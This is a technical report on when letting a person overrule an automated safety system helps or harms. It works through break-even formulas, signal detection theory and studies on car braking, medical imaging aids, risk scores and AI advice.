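# When human override makes automated safety systems safer, and how user skill changes the answer

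## What it means to override a safety system

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and then applies the brakes. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, defines it in its standard for light vehicles as a system that brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver is already braking. If the driver presses the accelerator just as the system starts to brake, the car has two conflicting commands and can follow only one. The pedal sends the computer the same signal whether the driver can see that the road is clear and that braking will only cause the car behind to hit them, has not seen a pedestrian, or has pressed the accelerator by mistake.

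When a driver and an automated safety system give conflicting commands, the driver's command prevails under the rules of UNECE, the United Nations commission whose forum harmonises vehicle regulations. Designers of aircraft and defibrillators, courts that use risk scores in bail decisions, and companies that run AI agents must also decide whether a person may overrule the system. A person with that power can correct the system's mistakes, but can also interfere when it is working properly. Whether the power to override prevents more accidents than it causes depends on how often each of these happens.

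An override is a person's action that stops, reverses or replaces what an automated safety system is doing or would do. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian the system has failed to detect is therefore overriding it, even though there was no automatic braking to cancel. Engineers sometimes use the word for the reverse, as Atkins (2009) does in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, where it refers to automation that takes control away from the driver. This report uses the more common sense, in which a person overrules a machine.

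A demand is an occasion on which the safety system must either act or correctly hold back. A child who runs into the road is a demand. So is a parked car on the outside of a bend, which is straight ahead for a second but requires no braking. A miss is a failure to act on a real danger, and a false alarm is an action when there is no danger. Engineers can reduce one by moving the threshold at which the system reacts, but this increases the other. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, remark that engineers are conservative by nature and would rather have more false alarms than more misses. A child running into the road is easy to count as a demand, but ordinary driving offers no natural count of the occasions on which a system rightly did nothing, so any published error rate depends on what someone chose to count.

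### Two kinds of human error

People also fail in two ways. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, sorts a driver's possible actions at a given moment into those the situation requires, those it allows and those it rules out. Leaving out a required action is an omission-like error. Inagaki and Sheridan give the example of a distracted driver who does not brake although the car in front is slowing hard. Taking an action that the situation rules out is a commission-like error. In their example, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up behind in the next lane.

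A driver may fail to notice something, misread it, or read it correctly but fail to foresee what will happen next. Inagaki and Sheridan add that a driver may understand the situation completely and still have too little time to act.

The computer also has to detect the two errors differently. To catch a missing brake application, it has to detect the danger ahead and then check whether the driver is braking, which a modern car's electronics register easily. To catch a bad lane change, it first has to infer what the driver intends, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the lane is free. An early guess is often wrong, but a later one leaves the driver less time to react to a warning. So a system that tries to prevent commission-like errors can also fail by misjudging the driver's intention.

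Drivers also seem to feel the difference. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested both kinds of support in driving-simulator studies published in 2007 and 2008. Drivers readily accepted a car that braked for them but did not fully accept one that blocked a lane change, although blocking prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The simulated computer made no mistakes, so false alarms during the experiment cannot explain the reluctance. For the same reason, the experiment is a poor guide to whether blocking is safe on real roads, where false alarms do occur.

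### How much authority a design leaves

A designer can leave the person more or less room, and the lane change shows the steps clearly.

The mildest design only warns the driver, for example that the next lane is not free. The driver remains fully in charge and can overrule the system by ignoring the warning. Inagaki notes that this design can fail if the driver has too little time to respond, is distracted, or dismisses the warning because of a reasonable but mistaken interpretation.

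Soft protection goes further by resisting the user, who can still overrule it with extra force or a deliberate step. In the lane-change example, the steering wheel stiffens slightly, and a driver who is sure of the manoeuvre turns it harder.

Under hard protection, the user cannot override the system's protective action. In a car, this means the system ignores the driver's steering for a while. The driver can still brake or swerve when the system has missed something, but cannot undo an intervention. Boeing and Airbus airliners differ in much the same way, since pilots can push through Boeing's limits but not Airbus's.

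If the computer is wrong and the lane is free, the warning annoys the driver, the stiff wheel makes the lane change harder, and the hard protection prevents it. If the computer is right, the ranking from best to worst reverses, because only hard protection works whether or not the driver is willing to give way.

In the most extreme case, a vehicle has no manual controls. On 30 July 2026, US federal regulators allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to start charging for rides in vehicles without steering wheels once it has state and local approval (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). The Zoox vehicle also lacks a brake pedal, an accelerator and rear-view mirrors (New Atlas, *Purpose-built robotaxis get official nod for paid operation in the US*). Its passengers therefore cannot correct a steering mistake or cause one by taking over. Robotaxis from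 its rival Waymo are converted ordinary cars that still have steering wheels and pedals.

### The principle of final human authority

Human-centred automation, a design approach that Charles Billings set out for aviation in a 1997 book, holds that when the person and the machine disagree, "the human must have final authority over the automation." The argument is that the person bears ultimate responsibility for safety, and that it would be unfair, and probably unsafe, to hold someone responsible for a machine they cannot command.

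Road law contained the same idea before any of these systems existed. Under Article 13.1 of the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control", so as to exercise proper care and be "at all times in a position to perform all manoeuvres required of him". Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver with the knowledge and skill needed to drive it. On a strict reading, even automatic braking breaches Article 13.1, because the machine analyses the situation, chooses the action and carries it out.

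The guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a collaboration between government, industry and universities since 1991, similarly call for assistance systems that drivers can override while the systems are operating. Inagaki reports that, besides responsibility, the Japanese authorities were concerned that drivers would stop paying attention to traffic if the car performed every safety action automatically. Manufacturers therefore designed the automatic braking systems of the time to soften collisions rather than avoid them. Some project participants wanted to examine this concern more closely, because the restriction might deny a useful backup to drivers who could benefit from it, especially older drivers.

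Inagaki and Sheridan object to the principle itself, arguing that whether it is correct depends on context. Final authority helps only when the person's command is right, and a distracted or mistaken driver gives wrong commands or none. People need time to interpret warnings and do not always heed them, so if the computer were always right, it should almost obviously brake for a driver who fails to and stop a lane change that would end in a collision. Computers do make mistakes, so Inagaki and Sheridan also allow for errors in how the computer assesses the traffic and the driver. Automatic action still prevents more accidents than a warning does when the driver is wrong. But when the computer wrongly detects danger on a safe road, automatic braking does more damage than a needless warning, because the car behind may run into the one that brakes. They also turn the argument from responsibility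 against the principle, since it may be unwise to blame a person who had full authority but almost no time to use it. They conclude that a machine must sometimes be able to take control without a human command, at least temporarily.

This shows that the principle does not hold in every case, but it does not provide a replacement. Inagaki and Sheridan examine the accidents that automatic action prevents separately from the trouble it causes, and do not calculate the net effect. A designer who accepts their argument therefore still does not know whether a particular car should let the accelerator cancel the brakes. Atkins proposes a compromise in which the person has ultimate authority until the risk becomes "grave", when the automation takes over only to restore a safe state. But the automation also estimates the risk, so if the estimate is wrong, the driver loses authority just when it would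 have been useful.

Governments have since loosened the treaty. Under an amendment, a system that influences driving satisfies Article 13.1 if it conforms to the international technical regulations for vehicles or, failing that, if the driver can override it or switch it off. The text is in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), published in Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series. The amendment took effect on 23 March 2016, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*. Since then the treaty has not required an override for every system, although particular technical regulations may, and the one for emergency braking does. A later addition, Article 34bis, whose wording appears in a United Nations document, treats the requirement of a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that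 complies with the technical rules and with domestic law. It has effect only in the territory of the country where those rules apply.

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the forum requires such systems to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. It also amended about 90 existing regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. For these vehicles, regulators ask how well the system drives, whereas the drafters of 1968 asked whether a person could control the vehicle.

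### Three rates and the meaning of user skill

Comparing a system that a person can overrule with the same system left alone requires three rates. The automation error rate, a, is the share of demands on which the automation would do the wrong thing if left alone, whether through a miss or a false alarm. The correct-override rate, r, is the share of those errors that the user's override corrects. The harmful-override rate, s, is the share of the automation's correct actions, including correctly holding back, that the user's override turns into failures.

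r and s are shares of different things. If an automated system would go wrong on 10 demands in 1,000, r is a share of those 10 and s is a share of the other 990. A user who fails to act when the automation makes a mistake commits an omission-like error, which lowers r, while a user who interferes when the automation is right commits a commission-like error, which raises s.

User skill means how well a user performs on these demands, as reflected in r and s. Years of experience and drivers' opinions of their own driving are poor measures of it. Inagaki points out that emergency braking activates so rarely that an ordinary driver may never see it often enough to learn accurately how it behaves. Someone can drive for twenty years without meeting such a demand. When one does come, the driver has only a few seconds to notice what the car is doing, judge whether it is right, decide and act. Article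 8 of the convention requires skill in driving the vehicle, but a driver can have that skill and still be unable to tell a false alarm from a correct response to a pedestrian the driver has not yet seen.

Neither rate measures skill on its own. A driver who always presses the accelerator when the car brakes by itself will correct every false alarm that triggers the brakes, but will also defeat the braking every time it is needed. A driver who never touches the pedals will do neither. Both follow a fixed habit and cannot tell necessary braking from a false alarm. A skilled user combines a high r with a low s, and users differ widely in how close they come to this. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the same variation as a problem for designers. They think it almost impossible to find one alarm threshold that satisfies all drivers, because a judgement of "unsafe" that suits one driver will not suit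 another with different skill or a different sense of risk.

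## The break-even condition for a single user

A designer choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures can compare the expected value of the two choices, weighting the good or harm of each possible outcome by its probability. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, based a simple criterion on this comparison. It requires the prior probability of a failure, the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both the person and the automation, the benefit of right decisions, and the harm of wrong ones.

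Their criterion chooses either the person or the automation, but an override involves both, because the automation acts first and the person may then change its action. Expected value is still the right measure, but the calculation has to start from r and s, because how well people detect danger on their own does not determine how well they correct a particular machine. For example, a driver who notices 60% of hazards unaided may notice hardly any of those the car misses if fog hides the same hazards from the driver and the camera.

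### Counting failures with and without the override

Suppose that every failure does the same harm, and that r and s stay fixed. If nobody can overrule the automation, the system fails on a share a of demands. If the user can, failures come from two sources. The automation errs and the user does not correct it, which happens on a(1 − r) of demands, or the automation is right and the user spoils the result, which happens on (1 − a)s. Together:

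failure rate with override = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

Subtracting this from a leaves ar − (1 − a)s, the failures prevented minus the failures caused. The override therefore helps when

ar > (1 − a)s, or equivalently r/s > (1 − a)/a.

The left side of the second version describes the user and the right side describes the machine. Setting the two sides equal and solving for a gives the break-even error rate, s/(r + s). Overrides prevent more failures than they cause only if the automation errs more often than this.

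The same two terms appear in work on different systems. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies them to doctors who read breast X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious features, though the tool only advises and the doctor always decides. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the break-even condition for a language model that revises an existing answer. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), an analyst sets a limit on an algorithm's output. A limit that is too tight cuts off correct outputs, so harmful overrides can come from standing rules as well as hasty reactions.

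Suppose a user corrects 60% of the automation's errors (r = 0.6) and spoils one in 200 of its correct actions (s = 0.005). Over 10,000 demands, this user has the following effect on a machine that errs 1% of the time and on one that errs 0.5% of the time.

| Per 10,000 demands | Machine errs 1% of the time | Machine errs 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without override | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the user corrects | 60 | 30 |
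| Correct actions the user spoils | 49.5 | 49.75 |
| Failures with override | 89.5 | 69.75 |

The override cuts failures from 100 to 89.5 with the first machine but raises them from 50 to 69.75 with the second. The user is equally skilled in both cases, but the second machine leaves half as many errors to correct and slightly more correct actions to spoil. The break-even error rate for this user is 0.005/0.605, about 0.83%, which lies between the two machines' error rates.

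A manufacturer could easily overlook this loss, because failures with the override still fall from 89.5 to 69.75 when the better model replaces the old one. To see the loss, the manufacturer would have to compare the new model with and without the override.

Rearranging the formula as s + a(1 − r − s) shows the limit of such progress. Even a perfect machine would leave 50 failures per 10,000 demands, all caused by the user. Strigini and colleagues point out the same floor for X-ray readers, which a better tool cannot lower unless the reader's skills change too. In their numerical example, which uses invented figures of a realistic size, readers miss 14% of cancers on easy films when the tool has succeeded and 18% when it has failed. Because the tool makes so little difference to readers on easy films, cutting its misses on those films to a tenth lowers the overall share of missed cancers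 only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult films, which are much rarer, lowers it to 17.1%.

### How selective the user has to be

To break even, the user must be (1 − a)/a times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct action. Reitich notes that this ratio rises from 3 when the starting success rate is 75% to 19 when it is 95%. It is 99 at an error rate of 1%, 199 at 0.5%, and 9,999 at one error in 10,000. The user in the example has a ratio of 120, which is enough for a machine with a 1% error rate but not for one with a 0.5% error rate.

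Raising r also has a limited effect, because a user can't correct more errors than the machine makes. If the user in the example corrected all 50 errors of the better machine but still spoiled 49.75 correct actions, the override would prevent a net 0.25 failures per 10,000 demands. Halving s would help more, because the user would spoil only about 25 correct actions while still correcting 30 errors, which would make the override worth having again. Training for users of a reliable machine should therefore focus mainly on when not to override it.

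When the harms are equal, the power to override improves decisions only if more than half of the overrides that change the outcome are corrections. In the example, 55% are corrections with the first machine and 38% with the second. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), people's judgements about when and how to depart from algorithmic recommendations are typically incorrect. Where that is true and the harms are equal, the power to override makes decisions worse, but the people may still be skilled. The user in the example is 120 times more likely to correct the machine when it errs than to spoil its action when it is right, yet most of this user's overrides with the better machine are mistakes.

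At the other extreme is a user whose interventions are unrelated to whether the machine is right. Then r equals s and the break-even error rate is 50%, so this user helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) reports a case very close to this. People who could overrule an automated deception detector corrected 51 of its 95 errors and overturned 114 of its 215 correct judgements, both about 53%. The machine alone was wrong in 31% of cases, which is below the break-even rate, and overrides raised the number of errors from 95 to 158.

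Having some ability to recognise the system's errors does not guarantee that a user's overrides improve decisions either. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that they could recognise some errors, and De-Arteaga and colleagues reasonably take it as a warning against full automation. Whether the overrides improved decisions on balance also depends on how often the score was wrong and how often the staff rejected a correct one.

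### Measuring the two rates

Comparing total failures before and after adding an override gives the override's net effect but not r or s. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, answered 191 of 200 mathematics problems correctly at first and 183 after revising its own answers. The model might have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight correct answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. Predicting what will happen when the machine improves requires knowing how many errors were corrected and how many correct answers were spoiled, which requires a record of each case before and after the intervention.

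Reitich kept such records for two other language models on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 alone got 81 wrong. When it solved the problems again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions, it corrected 32 of those errors but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct answers. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 errors and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct answers. These results confirm that intervention can do much harm when most initial answers are right and help a lot when most are wrong. However, r and s also changed when the models swapped roles, so the results don't isolate the effect of the starting point. The rates are also not a guide to human skill, because no person took part.

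Accident reports are a poor source for these rates. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, reviewed 37 accidents in aviation, industry and elsewhere. Drawing on an earlier book by Degani, they observe that switching automation off in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster, and so has leaving it on. Both terms in the failure formula therefore describe failures that happen in practice. But when a user successfully corrects the automation, there is usually no accident to investigate, so a collection of accidents includes the harm overrides do and very little of the good.

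Even well-measured rates apply only to the set of demands they were measured on. In the X-ray example, 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult to see, compared with 10% in ordinary practice. With the same readers and tool, this difference lowers the share of cancers that readers miss from 23.5% in the trial to 18.9% in practice. Rates can also drift as people get used to a machine, which the calculation here ignores.

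An ideal user would change both rates deliberately. Knowing that the machine had become more reliable, such a user would demand stronger evidence before overruling it, and s would fall along with a. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this in theory: if people combine their own information with the AI's optimally, the AI alone never does better than the person with the AI. The result changes if people overlook how much of their information overlaps with the AI's and in effect count the shared part twice. The AI then does better alone once its capability passes a certain level, and when the overlap is severe, that level is the person's own capability. The break-even condition therefore applies to people who go on intervening much as they did before, and doesn't show that human judgement must eventually become worthless.

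### When the harms are unequal

A machine that stops for no reason usually does less damage than one that fails to stop for a person. To allow for this, let H be the harm from an automation error that nobody corrects, and K the harm from a correct action that the user spoils. The override helps when

arH > (1 − a)sK,

and the break-even error rate becomes sK/(rH + sK).

Someone who supervises an industrial machine and can only press a stop button can correct only misses, and can do harm only by stopping the machine needlessly. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a needless stop, and r and s are still 0.6 and 0.005, the break-even error rate drops from 0.83% to about 0.083%. The override is then well worth having on the machine that errs 0.5% of the time, because the 30 misses the person corrects would have done as much harm as 300 needless stops, and the person causes about 50.

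Now suppose the person can only cancel a stop that the machine has begun. Cancelling can prevent a needless stop, but it can also let a dangerous movement continue. With the same rates and tenfold difference in harm, the break-even error rate rises to about 7.7%, so the person would make even the machine that errs 1% of the time more dangerous.

The tenfold difference is an assumption, and it can be very inaccurate in traffic because needless braking does much more harm when another vehicle is close behind. A designer has to estimate the harm for the conditions in which the system will operate.

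### Misses and false alarms

A single r and a single s can hide the fact that a user is good at one kind of correction and bad at the other. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 demands are real dangers on the road, and the car's automatic braking misses 40 of them and brakes needlessly 60 times, so its error rate is again 1%. The driver notices unwanted braking at once and cancels it 54 times out of 60, but brakes in only 6 of the 40 missed cases, because nothing draws attention to a pedestrian the car has missed. The driver also cancels the braking in 30 real emergencies and brakes needlessly 19.5 times on average.

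| Driver's override | Failures prevented | Failures caused |
|---|---|---|
| Braking when the car does not | 6 misses | 19.5 needless stops |
| Cancelling the car's braking | 54 needless stops | 30 misses |

Overall, r and s are still 0.6 and 0.005, so failures still fall from 100 to 89.5. But needless stops fall from 60 to 25.5 while misses rise from 40 to 64. If a miss does ten times the harm of a needless stop, total harm rises from the equivalent of 460 needless stops to 665.5.

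The two pedals should also be treated differently. If a miss and a needless stop are equally harmful, the driver's use of the accelerator prevents 24 more failures than it causes, while use of the brake causes 13.5 more than it prevents. If a miss is ten times as harmful, braking reduces total harm by the equivalent of 40.5 needless stops, and accelerating increases it by the equivalent of 246. A designer who accepted these figures would let the driver add braking but not cancel it, as hard protection does.

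Considering only one kind of failure can be just as misleading. Strigini and colleagues use the same equations for missed cancers and false alarms, but work through only the missed cancers. In their example, the tool fails to mark the relevant features in about 10% of the cancers seen in ordinary practice, while readers who use it miss about 19%. A hospital that relied only on those figures might remove the reader and recall every patient whose film the tool has marked. But much of the reader's value lies in dismissing false alarms, which are frequent because designers of such tools accept them to keep misses low. Without the reader, the hospital would recall a great many healthy people.

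### Why the redundancy formula always favours adding a person

Engineers often add a second safeguard so that an accident requires both to fail. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this to people and AI systems that look for hazards in a laboratory. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI system misses 30%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who misses 50%, adding the same AI system reduces the misses to 15%.

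Radpour uses this to argue against declaring an AI system unsafe merely because it scores below 70% on a test by itself. The argument is sound to a point, since a mediocre assistant can catch hazards that a competent person overlooks. But the formula multiplies the two miss rates, and their order doesn't matter, so it also favours adding any person to any machine. By this formula, someone who spots one hazard in 100 would reduce the AI system's misses from 30% to 29.7%, and even someone who spots none could not raise them above 30%.

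The usual objection is that the person and the machine do not fail independently. Suppose each misses 20% of the difficult half of hazards and none of the easy half, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within the difficult half, both miss 2% of all hazards, twice what multiplying their overall rates predicts. People may also depend on the machine. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes an operator who fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer has raised no alarm. Radpour accepts that errors of this kind are the most dangerous and that the benefit depends on people acting on good advice.

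Correcting for dependence makes the person's estimated benefit more realistic but cannot make it negative. The hazards that both the person and the machine miss cannot outnumber those the machine misses, so at worst the person appears useless. The formula cannot show that the person is harmful because it has no term for the person spoiling something the machine got right. In the notation used here, it gives a failure rate of a(1 − r), which is the full expression with s set to zero. For the machine that errs 0.5% of the time, it predicts 20 failures per 10,000 demands, while the full expression gives 69.75. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, avoids this omission by requiring oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

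Radpour's case is easier to defend because the AI only advises and false alarms count as "operational friction". The formula can approximate a similar case with a person, such as a supervisor who can only stop a machine that can safely stand idle. It fails for a driver who can cancel emergency braking, because the driver can cause a collision that the braking would have prevented.

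## How well users can tell when the automation is wrong

The rates r and s each depend on how well the user can tell the machine's errors from its correct actions and on how much evidence the user wants before stepping in. Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people and sensors pick out signals from noise, separates these two factors.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Each time an automated system acts or holds back, the user forms a stronger or weaker impression that it is wrong, and the theory treats the strength of this impression as a number. When a car brakes by itself, the driver may strongly suspect a mistake if the road looks empty, but only weakly if something is moving near the kerb. Impressions tend to be stronger when the system really is wrong, but some correct actions look more like mistakes than some real mistakes do.

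The simplest version of the theory represents these impressions as two bell curves of equal width, one for when the machine is right and one for when it is wrong. The sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the curves' peaks, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the user cannot tell when the machine is wrong. If d′ is 3, the curves overlap only a little.

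The threshold is how strong the impression must be before the user steps in. The share of the "wrong" curve above the threshold is r, and the share of the "right" curve above it is s. Both rates fall as the threshold rises, so a user needs greater sensitivity to correct more errors while spoiling fewer correct actions.

The sensitivity equals z(r) − z(s), where z(r) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share r of the area under the curve below it. The user in the earlier calculations, with r = 0.6 and s = 0.005, has a sensitivity of 2.83. The people who overruled the automated deception detector rejected its right and wrong judgements about equally often, so their sensitivity was close to zero.

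### Why rarer errors call for more evidence

Suppose a driver has an impression that is 50 times as likely to arise when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The chance that the machine is wrong this time still depends on how often it errs. If it errs on 10% of demands, the chance is 85%. If it errs on 1%, the chance is 34%, and if it errs on one demand in 10,000, about 0.5%. The impression is equally informative in each case, but a more reliable machine produces far more correct actions that look wrong for every error it makes.

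*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives the standard rule for the best threshold, which depends on how common the event is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a mistaken override and a missed one are equally harmful, the rule is to step in only on impressions that are at least (1 − a)/a times as likely when the machine is wrong as when it is right, where a is the probability that the machine is wrong.

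The break-even condition requires r/s to exceed the same ratio. But r/s is an average over all the impressions that make a user step in, whereas the best threshold applies to the weakest of them. The user with r = 0.6 and s = 0.005 has an average of 120 but steps in on impressions as weak as 27 to 1, which would be the right threshold for a machine that errs 3.6% of the time. If the machine errs 1% of the time, this user's overrides help on balance, but those based on the weakest impressions do harm. Raising the threshold to 99 to 1, the right level for this machine, would avoid about 38 spoiled actions per 10,000 demands and lose about 18 corrections.

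The table compares this user with an equally sensitive one who sets the best threshold for each machine.

| Failures per 10,000 demands | Machine errs 1% of the time | Machine errs 0.5% of the time | Machine errs 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Override, same threshold for every machine | 89.5 | 69.75 | 50.4 |
| Override, best threshold for each machine | 70.1 | 38.9 | 0.98 |

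With the most reliable machine, the best threshold for stepping in is so high that the user almost never does. In a million demands, the machine makes 100 errors. The user corrects about three of them and wrongly overrides one or two correct actions, so the override has almost no benefit but does no net harm.

### Why an ideal user never loses

A user of any sensitivity can set the threshold so high that no impression reaches it. Then r and s are both zero, and the failure rate is a, the same as with no override. An ideal user chooses the threshold that minimizes expected failures, so their expected failure rate cannot be higher than a.

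To find that threshold, the user has to know how often the machine misses real dangers and how often it gives false alarms. Douer and Meyer show that an ideal user applies a different threshold depending on what the machine does. In 10,000 demands, the car from the earlier example brakes correctly 960 times and wrongly 60 times. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the driver should cancel the braking only on evidence of at least 16 to 1 that it is a mistake. The car is right not to brake 8,940 times and wrong 40 times, so when it doesn't brake, the driver should do so only on evidence of at least about 224 to 1 that braking is needed.

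If a miss does ten times as much harm as a needless stop, the order reverses, and the driver needs evidence of 160 to 1 to cancel the braking but only about 22 to 1 to brake when the system hasn't. Few drivers could state these thresholds for their own car.

So when an override does more harm than good, the user has made a slip, such as pressing the wrong pedal, or misjudged the machine's reliability, their own ability, or the strength of the evidence. The argument also assumes that the user weighs the harms as the designer does. A train driver who worries more about delays than the safety engineers do may cancel automatic braking on weaker evidence and still be rational by their own values. Douer and Meyer find that when user and designer value outcomes very differently, even an ideal user relies less on the machine, including when the machine is much better at detecting the danger.

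### The limit on what the pair can achieve

How much can an ideal user add? Here Douer and Meyer use d′ for how well each party detects the danger itself, rather than for how well the user detects the machine's errors. If the person's sensitivity is d′H and the machine's is d′A, the sensitivity of the two together is at least as high as the better of them and at most

√(d′H² + d′A²).

This upper limit comes from earlier work by Pollack and Madans. It assumes that the person and the machine have uncorrelated information, that both use the same values for the outcomes, and that their information is combined in the best possible way.

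If real dangers make up half of all demands and all mistakes do equal harm, a machine with a sensitivity of 2 is right 84.1% of the time, and a person with a sensitivity of 1 is right 69.1% of the time. Together they can reach a sensitivity of at most 2.24, or 86.8% correct, and only if the machine reports how strong its evidence is. A car that only brakes or does not brake gives the driver much less information, and the best possible result falls to 84.8%. To achieve it, the driver has to let the machine's action stand on about 97% of demands.

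So this person can add at most 0.7 percentage points to the machine's accuracy, while a fairly ordinary misjudgement lowers accuracy by more than that. If the person believes the machine is only as good as they are, and sets the threshold accordingly, the pair is right 82.1% of the time, two points below the machine alone. Overrating the machine does much less harm here, because someone who thinks it almost infallible will hardly ever override and can lose no more than the 0.7 points that ideal overrides would have added.

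Douer and Meyer's model measures how much influence a person really has when working with an automated system. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator decides whether to fire. They measure the operator's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's classification is known. A value of 1 means the operator decides independently of the machine, and 0 means the machine's classification fully determines the action. For an ideal operator, the value falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. They warn that people who contribute so little may lose motivation or interfere more than they should. Their model ignores time, so it treats an operator who must approve every shot like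 one who has to abort a shot already under way, a difference that matters a great deal for a driver with two seconds to react.

### Tuning the machine for the pair

A designer can also change how readily the machine reacts by adjusting its alarm threshold. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) examined this for factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person then checks the data and decides what to do. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. When Sorkin and Woods modelled the monitor and the person as two noisy, partly correlated detectors, this threshold did not give the best result for the pair.

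The alarm threshold affects how the person works as well as what the monitor detects. An operator with time to spare can check and dismiss many false alarms, so a sensitive alarm does little harm and catches more faults. An operator who is already busy may check the same alarms hastily or ignore them. Sorkin and Woods conclude that designers can gain a great deal by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. Their result concerns alarms, which do nothing until a person responds. In a car that brakes by itself, a false alarm also does harm before the driver can check it, so designers have less room to make the system oversensitive and rely on the driver to correct its mistakes.

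### Why the user need not be better than the machine

People should sometimes overrule a machine even when they are no better at the task than it is. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a model of advice-taking in which a person and an AI each judge a case with two possible answers. If they agree, the person keeps the answer. If they disagree, the person either follows the AI or rejects its advice.

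Let p be the share of cases that the person would judge correctly alone. When the two disagree, let HR be the rate at which the person follows correct advice and FAR the rate at which the person follows wrong advice. (The letters stand for hit rate and false-alarm rate, but this has nothing to do with false alarms from the machine.) If the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the rates used in the break-even condition are

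r = p(1 − FAR) and s = (1 − p)(1 − HR).

Overriding the automation corrects an error when the advice is wrong and the person judges the case correctly, but it introduces an error when the advice is right and the person misjudges the case.

In a hypothetical case, a machine is right 90% of the time, and two users each follow its advice 80% of the time when it is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong.

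| | User who is right 70% of the time alone | User who is right 80% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected (r) | 35% | 40% |
| Correct actions spoiled (s) | 6% | 4% |
| Break-even error rate | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy with override | 88.1% | 90.4% |

Both users are clearly worse than the machine, but the second one improves on it. The dividing line is an accuracy of about 78%. In general, an override helps if

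p/(1 − p) × (1 − FAR)/(1 − HR) > (1 − a)/a.

The first factor is the odds that the user is right. The second is the rate at which the user rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which they reject correct advice, which is 2.5 for both users here. Someone who always follows their own judgement rejects both equally often, so their second factor is 1. That person does have to be better than the machine.

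Berger and colleagues also measured these rates, by combining ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. When the AI's advice differed from a person's own answer, people accepted it only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. If that ratio held for a machine that is right 90% of the time, a user would need to be right about 88% of the time when working alone to improve on it.

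The AI systems in these tasks were right in 77% of cases on average. For every 100 cases, people corrected roughly 10 of the AI's 23 errors and rejected about 14 of its 77 correct answers, so r is about 0.45 and s about 0.18. The break-even error rate is then 28%. The AI erred less often than that, so the overrides did more harm than good on average. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.8, far below the 2.83 used in the earlier calculations, which seem to have assumed too skilled a user.

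These figures are an uncertain guide to safety systems. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds. More importantly, the AI only gave advice, so people who did nothing kept their own answers, whereas a driver who does nothing when a car brakes by itself lets it keep braking. The same reluctance to act could therefore lead people to reject advice often in an experiment but override a car very rarely.

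The data show that users can fail by accepting too little of the AI's advice or by not recognising its mistakes. In one task, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so they would have done much better by accepting more advice, even if they got no better at recognising when it was wrong. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and they were already about equally inclined to accept and reject advice, so only getting better at recognising the AI's mistakes would have helped them much. Training people to trust the AI more would therefore help the first group but do little for the second.

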